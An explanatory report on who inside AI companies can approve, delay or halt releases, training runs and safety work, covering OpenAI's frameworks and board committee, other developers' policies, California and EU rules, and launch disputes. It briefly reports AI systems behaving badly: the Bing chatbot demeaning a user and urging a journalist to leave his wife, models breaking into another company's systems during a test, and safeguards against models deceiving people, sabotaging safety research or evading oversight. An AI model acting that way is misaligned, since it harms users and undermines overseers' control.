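# Who can approve or stop safety work in AI companies, and what approval delays do

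## What needs approval and who can give it

Safety staff at artificial intelligence companies test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways a product could hurt its users, design safeguards and study why models misbehave. Often they can only make a recommendation, and a product head, a chief executive or a board decides. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question inside an organisation, and a company divides these rights among many people. How it divides them affects which risky products reach the public and how fast safety initiatives move. A safety initiative is anything a safety team wants done, such as a test, a product fix, a research project or work with outside evaluators.

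### Five kinds of decision

To approve a model, a company makes at least five kinds of decision, at different times and often through different people.

The best-known decision that needs approval is whether to release a product or a model. Companies may set a release gate, a point that the product may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Approval can also be limited to certain users or uses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the developer's own report on a model it tested in early 2026, records a decision not to make the model generally available and to give it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

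Decisions about training a model and using it inside the company come before the decision to release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as a developer making a model available within its own organization. Such a model may write the company's code and act on its systems, so some risks begin before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. That month the company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported. Such a pause is a different decision from holding back a release.

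Lawmakers make the same distinction. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show compliance with its AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers of the riskiest models who sign the code commit to deciding whether to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California's law on frontier developers requires large companies to send a state office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The distinction matters to safety staff because a team that can block only the public launch may have no say over months of internal use.

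Adding a safeguard to a live product, such as a filter on certain answers or a change that makes the model refuse more requests, may annoy customers. The engineers who must build it usually report to the product side. If the safeguard is not approved, the product keeps running as it was.

Someone must also decide how many people and how much computing power the safety team gets. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the full text of the European code for general-purpose AI, asks management to oversee the staff, money, access to information and computing power provided to those who manage risk. The most drastic staffing decision is whether to keep a team at all. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

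The fifth decision is what to share outside the company. Safety researchers may want to publish a finding, warn another company or let outsiders examine a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations, under protocols for the scope of their work, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Even after a company agrees to let outsiders in, somebody still has to decide what they may see and publish.

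### The parties, and where a safety team can stand

Five parties appear in most accounts of these decisions. The product team builds the product, sets the launch date and gains most visibly from the launch. The safety team tests the product and reports its findings. An internal advisory group of senior people from several departments, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reads the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a small leadership group usually makes the final decision inside the company. A committee of the board of directors oversees that decision and in some companies can reverse it.

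The pattern has exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared several developers' written policies and found that Anthropic's chief executive shares the release decision with an officer responsible for the safety policy. It also found that xAI's policy did not explicitly define how the company makes deployment decisions.

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists roles and requires that different people hold some of them. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those risks are handled, and may not also run research or product development. This separation matters because someone whose success depends on launches has a motive to judge the risks to be small.

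For any one decision, a safety team can stand in one of four positions:

- It is uninformed when it learns of the decision afterwards, or too late to examine anything.
- It is consulted when it has a right to be heard before someone else decides. This is an advisory role, and the person who decides may disagree and carry on.
- It can delay when it can hold a proposal for some time, for example until a test is complete, but cannot keep it back for good.
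- It can veto when it can stop the proposal without anyone else's agreement.

A safety team's authority depends on the decision. The same team might have a veto over which employees may use an untested model, only advise on the public release, and learn about a change to a live product from the company blog. Titles are also a poor guide to a team's authority. If the chief executive can override the team's veto and does so within an hour, the team has only delayed the decision by an hour. But a delay can matter more than it seems, because a three-week wait may kill a feature that the company built for a particular event.

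### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart shows who has formal authority, the right to decide under the rules, but whoever holds that right may not control the outcome. The standard treatment of this distinction, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), defines real authority as effective control over decisions and argues that it depends on who has the information.

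Their model has a boss and a subordinate, who can carry out one project or none. There are several possible projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. At least one of them is bad enough that a person who knows nothing would sooner do nothing than pick at random. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at rising cost. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth only αB to her on average, where α is a number between zero and one that measures how far their interests agree. When the boss has the formal right to decide, her expected payoff is

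E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her own investigation.

The first term covers cases where she knows the facts and chooses for herself. The second covers cases where only the subordinate knows them. He proposes the option he likes best, and she approves it because some benefit is better than none and an uninformed choice could be disastrous.

A subordinate who has no right to decide anything can still settle most outcomes. If, to use invented numbers, the boss is informed in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 90%, the boss makes her own choice in 20% of cases and follows the subordinate in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens.

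The chief executive can reject any launch but seldom has grounds of her own for doing so, because the product team brings the proposal and knows the product best. But if only the safety staff have run the tests, and the chief executive believes their aims are close to hers, their recommendation may in effect be the decision. The product team has more influence when it controls the test data or doesn't tell the safety team about the launch until the week before.

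Approvers need time to gather information about a proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to accept it. In a version of the model where the boss investigates after receiving a proposal, each day of checking uses up a day of the product's useful life, so she checks a product only briefly if it will soon be obsolete. A boss with many subordinates also examines each proposal less closely, and approves more proposals that she would have rejected had she known more.

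In the model, having the boss check everything can have two drawbacks. A subordinate who expects the boss to step in puts less work into finding good projects, because his findings will less often decide anything. He also helps the boss learn only if he expects to benefit more from her choice than from getting his own way, so he withholds what he knows when their interests are far apart. By this reasoning, a company that gives reviewers more formal power over a product team with very different goals could leave the reviewers with less to review.

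All this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. They point out that counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate can be misleading, because people don't make proposals they know will fail. If the leadership has never rejected an advisory group's advice, the group may be very influential, or it may have learned to avoid proposals the leadership would reject.

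### What happens if nobody decides

In the model, when both sides are ignorant, the project doesn't go ahead, because that is the default if nobody chooses. Companies sometimes have the opposite default. Once a launch has a date, an announcement and a marketing budget, the product may ship unless someone decides to stop it.

In an invented example, a company plans to add a memory feature to its chat assistant on a Thursday. On Monday, a safety tester sees the assistant repeat one user's private details to another in a few long test conversations. The cause could be a real leak or a fault in the test set-up, and the tester needs a week to find out which. The executive with the formal right to decide is travelling and not answering messages.

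In the first run, the launch plan is for the feature to go live on Thursday morning unless the executive stops it. The tester writes to the executive twice and gets no reply, and the feature goes live. In the second run, the feature goes live only once the executive has signed. The tester again writes twice and gets no reply, but this time the feature doesn't launch on Thursday, and the product manager is now the one telephoning hotels to reach the executive.

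The chart and the evidence are the same in both runs, but if no one answers, the proposal goes ahead in the first run and waits in the second. The company therefore risks a different mistake in each. If the leak is real, the first run ends in a false approval, because the company has let through a proposal it should have stopped. If the test was faulty, the second run keeps a sound feature from users until the executive signs, and it becomes a false rejection if the product manager gives up.

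"Go ahead unless stopped" also lets some problems through even when the boss knows about them. Aghion and Tirole work this out in a variant they call contingent delegation, where the subordinate starts without permission and the boss can halt the project later. Halting it at that point does her some harm, so she does it only if letting the project continue would harm her more. After a public launch, withdrawing a feature can mean refunds, angry customers and an embarrassed executive, so a concern that would have been enough to hold the feature on Wednesday may not be enough to withdraw it on Friday.

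One advantage of requiring a signature first is that an approver who knows little can refuse to sign until the other side shows evidence that rules out the worst outcome. In the model, this works with "hard" information, which the approver can verify without effort or expense once she has it, but not with an assurance. A release gate that requires specified test results applies the same idea.

However, the waiting rule protects users only when it delays something dangerous. Suppose the feature has shipped and the leak is real. The tester has a filter ready, but company rules forbid any change to a live product without the signature of the executive, who is still travelling. The rule that delayed the risky feature in the second run now delays the repair, so the leak continues.

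Some proposals set separate rules for stopping work and for restarting it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single government-backed effort to build very capable AI, would let any staff member who fears an imminent, extreme risk trigger a first halt. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Training would resume only after the technical team had given the board a safety case, an evidence-based argument that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

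### Two complaints

One complaint from critics of AI companies is that safety staff cannot stop launches, so a product ships on schedule even after they report a problem. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames the culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, a new approval rule would do little by itself, because staff would still have too little time to look for problems.

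The other complaint is that approval chains slow useful work. Every review delays improvements for customers by days, and safety work waits in the same queue. That same month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, made a related charge. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warned of an environment "where fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", and asked the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. They objected more to uncertainty than to the number of signatures, but uncertainty can cause similar delays, because a careful employee who does not know what the rules allow will ask first and wait. OpenAI disputes that its rules were unclear. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported the company's reply that an investigation had found that the three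 "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

Both complaints can be true of one company if its launches go ahead by default and its safety work needs permission. They are harder to fix together, because requiring an extra approval gives someone another chance to catch a dangerous launch but can also delay repairs and research if the same rule covers them.

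## How AI companies' written rules divide the release decision

Several large AI developers publish documents, usually called safety frameworks or scaling policies, that set out how they test a new model and who decides whether to release it. Most began as voluntary promises, but laws in California and Europe now attach legal duties to some of them. OpenAI has published most of the steps in its process, from the first test report up to a board committee that can halt a release.

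### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

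Under that definition of harm, the procedure doesn't cover a chatbot that makes a user's depression worse, or a feature that leaks private conversations, unless the damage could reach that scale. OpenAI also took political persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Safety staff who work on such harms need another way to stop a launch.

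The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to big changes in an existing product, such as letting customers retrain a model. It also applies to an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that only staff will use, if the agent is a substantial advance. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

Staff first run automated tests. A score above a level that OpenAI set in advance suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group considers all the evidence, not only the scores, and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts.

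Staff also write a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. The report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This instruction favours attaching conditions to a launch over advising against it.

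### The chief executive's decision

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the advisory group's participation. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot delay a launch by taking longer over its review.

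Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI presents this as a way to combine experience with fresh perspectives. But a member who advises against a launch the chief executive wants can stay in the group after that year only if the chief executive or a designee reappoints them.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It makes the group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, but the appendix on decision-making gives leadership "all final decisions". The person who decides whether to release the model can therefore also accept the remaining risk. Suppose the group finds that a model with High cyber ability needs a stricter filter, which would take three weeks to build. The chief executive could read the same report, judge the existing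 filter good enough and release the model that afternoon.

The group may still have considerable real authority. It reads the test reports closely, can ask for more testing, and may understand the evidence better than a chief executive who has many other things to approve. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, the chief executive would mostly follow the group's advice if the two had similar aims, at least for launches without strong commercial pressure.

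Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether leadership had rejected the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasoning behind its decision, but it doesn't promise to publish the recommendation or to announce that leadership rejected it. Employees could find out more easily, because they can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

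OpenAI promises to disclose one kind of loosening of its safety requirements. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the competitor has done so and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

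### What the board's safety committee can halt

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, oversees leadership's decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee may review them and demand information, and the full board may reverse them. OpenAI accepted stronger terms in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and set conditions for not objecting to it.

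The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching commitments.

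On paper, the committee can veto a release that the advisory group recommended and the chief executive approved, and it does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

The committee's power over earlier stages is less certain. It oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but the only halt named in the agreements is a halt to release. Whether it could also stop a training run or employees' use of an unreleased model may depend on the contract's wording. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has not published that wording or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

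The committee also has to hear about a problem before it can act. The chair may attend every board meeting of the commercial company and receives the same information as its directors. But the members are part-time, and in September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The California agreement requires the commercial company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but if the committee relied on this, the company would be supplying the people who investigate it.

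There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that it could ask for a delay until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This testimony is better evidence than a clause in an agreement, but it comes from the committee's own chair and doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive refused.

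Kolter also described a wider remit for the committee than the advisory group has under the *Preparedness Framework*. He told O'Brien that the committee considers AI's effects on people's mental health, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It could therefore halt a badly designed chatbot even if the chatbot fell well short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

According to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, the committee's members in September 2024 were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman had left the committee that year. It still had four members in November 2025, and all but Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the agreements require of the committee's chair. The other members can serve on both boards, so they may be overseeing decisions they share responsibility for as directors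 of the commercial company.

Paul Christiano, a well-known critic of the industry's pace who studies how to keep AI systems under human control, has since joined them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he announced that he would sit on the nonprofit's board and on the committee, and wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment may also meet another condition of the agreements, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain had found no such director by early September, and Christiano's statement, published on 9 September, mentions no other board.

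### A second framework, written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The section on responsibility names no individuals. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for European purposes. The document refers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release, so the chief executive still has the final say.

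The newer framework has a lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*, since it includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. But it applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework has no equivalent rule. It also makes outside testing optional, while in the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI says it will work with outside testers when a launch warrants it and suitable testers are available.

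Not For Private Gain called the new framework "watered-down" and argued that it casts doubt on the promises found only in the old one. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said that the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both can be right, because OpenAI may follow the older rules faithfully and a regulator may still find it easier to enforce the document that OpenAI wrote for regulators.

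### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two recent developments as background: OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, and early signs indicated that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

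OpenAI's 2025 framework has no finished safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the old framework on 1 September, while OpenAI was still preparing the new one. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards when it should already have had standards to apply, but credited it with recognising the problem and slowing its training in the meantime.

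OpenAI had apparently not finished the rewrite by 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It does not appear to have published a replacement for the *Preparedness Framework* since then.

The September guidelines do divide power differently, at least over training. They concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Before such a run starts or continues, staff should write a safety case for it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that follows. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. A panel of senior leaders then reviews the case. It includes a research head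 or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

OpenAI's guidelines give the head of safety a veto over training, while the Safety Advisory Group can only advise on release. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run now pauses automatically instead of continuing. The Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety arguments, and the leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety in performance reviews. OpenAI described these as early guidelines that it was still putting into practice and expected to revise.

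The people who apply the rules can also change. The May framework lets the Head of Preparedness, among others, propose amendments, but according to Constantin, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree over whether that official's team still existed after a July reorganisation.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other developers

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make sure that the policy works. Staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, much as at OpenAI, and other internal teams commented on them. The two then decided, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust, a separate body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, had no vote on the release under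 the policy.

If both signatures are required, the officer has a veto, which no member of OpenAI's advisory group has. But the officer is a company employee, and the 2025 policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two signatories. Axios reported that when OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

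Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The company makes the model generally available only after the "appropriate" governance body has judged that case adequate. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but did not specify which one would act in a given case. The September 2025 version also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

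| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the reports, with comments from other teams | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | No separate procedure, though the board is informed first | No separate procedure |
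| Is internal deployment covered? | Yes for significant new agents; only partly in the framework written for regulators | Partly, mainly through security rules | Yes for large-scale use of some models |
| Must the company disclose overrides? | Not to the public; employees can request the recommendation | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published shorter rules in early 2025, and all three left the decision to senior managers. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Microsoft gave the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who received the test results and a recommendation. Amazon's senior leadership had to approve the safeguards for any model that crossed a danger threshold. xAI's policy had no explicit procedure for the decision.

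### What the law requires

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework must describe how the company governs its implementation internally, but the law doesn't say who must have the power to stop a release. A company can comply whether its internal group has a veto or only an advisory role, as long as it describes the arrangement accurately and follows it.

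New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. From the start of 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have required them to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Regulators would then have had someone to question, but the requirement would not by itself have given those staff any power over a launch.

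The European code of practice covers people's roles in the most detail. It separates those who run research and products from those who monitor the risks, and calls for a supervisory body, such as a committee of the board, to oversee the whole process. Someone must also check independently that the process works. The company still chooses who makes the release decision. OpenAI's supervisory body is the board of its Irish subsidiary, while the people who train its models are in San Francisco.

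These laws also affect how companies change their rules. OpenAI has committed to assess its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company can therefore still weaken a rule, but it has to make the change public.

### How one sentence became a legal dispute

The wording of a company's rules can matter a great deal, as a dispute over an OpenAI coding model showed. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and Altman said it was the first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Nolan, these safeguards were meant to prevent the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. SB 53 requires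 developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. Its tests, and the judgment of internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law, but conceded that the rule's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

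Each side can cite part of the text. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the safeguards for High cyber ability include protection against misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) for "large-scale internal deployment". That entry has no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy are in the neighbouring column, which explains the danger that the safeguards address. The Midas Project could say that an explanation of the danger doesn't limit the rule.

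OpenAI's reading has support in the next table, which lists a requirement for a report on misalignment safeguards under the heading of long-range autonomy. But the entry requires the report whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any category. OpenAI needed this report for GPT-5.3-Codex if the heading is only a label, but not if it makes long-range autonomy a condition.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, someone has to establish that the model lacks autonomy. Nolan reported that OpenAI has no definitive test for autonomy and uses substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that also took part in the Not For Private Gain review, said the documents did not look ambiguous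 to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Violations of SB 53 can lead to fines in the millions of dollars, which gives outsiders some leverage over a rule that OpenAI once interpreted by itself. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI now designates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months after the complaint, as its framework under the Californian law. It contains no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards when a model reaches a high level of cyber ability. OpenAI hasn't linked this to the dispute, and a document meant for several legal systems may be general for other reasons. But anyone making a similar complaint would now first have to show that the detailed rule in the older framework is legally binding.

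### Deadlines, disagreements and changes to the rules

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum time for the Safety Advisory Group's review, so a Capabilities Report could arrive the evening before a launch and still follow the procedure. The group can ask for more tests, but leadership can decide before the results arrive. OpenAI has a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly and require the group to act at once, but no rule that slows the process when a launch date leaves the group too little time. A guaranteed number of days would give the group's members a modest power to delay, even without a veto.

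The framework also has few rules for disagreement within the group. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. The framework doesn't require a vote or a written dissent. If five members thought a model was unsafe and the chair disagreed, the chief executive might receive a recommendation to release it without being told how many members objected. The dissenting reports in the September guidelines would help with this problem for training runs, but those guidelines don't replace the release procedure.

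OpenAI employees who disagree can report a suspected violation through an internal policy, and the company promises to investigate. In October 2026, after their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues took their concerns to three bodies at once: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three were responsible for overseeing safety. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks mentions the Mission Advisory Council, so the published rules don't show what it may decide.

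The people whom the rules restrain can also change them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides through the usual procedure. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the newer framework and presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The text doesn't require the committee's approval, but the committee might be able to insist on it through its contractual approval right, depending on terms that OpenAI has not published.

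The committee's powers are better protected, because OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing them. That duty doesn't cover the thresholds or the advisory group's procedure. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, but the board had to approve them and consult the trust. This would make it harder for an executive to change an inconvenient rule shortly before a launch, unless the board was equally eager to launch.

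## Launches that went ahead without or against safety review

Press reports, court testimony and one company's own account describe five launches since 2022 in which a safety review failed or came close to failing. The reviews went wrong in four ways:

- The company skips the review, so the people whose job is to object don't see the product in time.
- Reviewers object, but somebody changes their finding before it reaches the people who decide.
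- Reviewers have too little time to find or confirm a problem.
- Reviewers sense a problem but can't measure it, and the people who decide trust a favourable number instead.

A veto would have helped in only some of these cases, because reviewers can't veto a launch they don't know about and are unlikely to veto one before they find a problem with it.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the Bing trial in India

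Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI since 2019 and builds products on its models. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review new models. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the board before it was first released or used in other products. For each review, staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft then ran a second review of the finished product, where it could add further protections and test whether they worked.

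When Microsoft described the board, it did not say what would happen if the two companies disagreed, or whether a small trial with real users counted as a release.

Microsoft tested an AI model in its search engine, Bing, in India in late 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed the model was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported his claim in June 2024, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. If Kokotajlo was right, the board had no time to examine the model before people used it.

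Some users in India found problems themselves. Fortune (2023) described a chatbot that told a user named Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt". Microsoft had tried several models in India, so it is unclear which one wrote those answers.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell the company's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

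Microsoft began opening the new Bing to the public in February 2023. OpenAI had advised it to go slowly because reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Siasat Daily relayed in *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead, and within days Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a conversation in which the chatbot, which also called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

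Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, since professional testers may not talk to a chatbot for hours about their marriages. But Microsoft had already tried its chatbot outside the lab, and Gupta's conversation took place months before the launch.

Microsoft's account of the Indian trial changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". In 2024 a spokesman first denied to Roose that the trial had used GPT-4. Roose reported that after the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The board could still have reviewed GPT-4, as Microsoft said it did, after the trial and before the wider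 launch.

A veto would not have stopped the Indian trial, because the board did not know about it. A technical lock might have stopped it, such as one that prevented Microsoft's engineers from connecting an unreleased model to a live product without the board's approval.

The February launch is harder to judge. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider release once it learned of the trial, so it might not have used a veto. The people at OpenAI who advised going slowly might have vetoed the release. A veto would probably have delayed Bing by weeks or months, and users would have had fewer bizarre conversations but waited longer for a tool that many of them liked.

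### Who decides that GPT-4 Turbo needs a review?

In late 2023, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a dispute arose inside the company over whether the model had to go to the same board. OpenAI announced the model, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, that November.

The best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. She also testified that Altman had not been telling the truth (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026).

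Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

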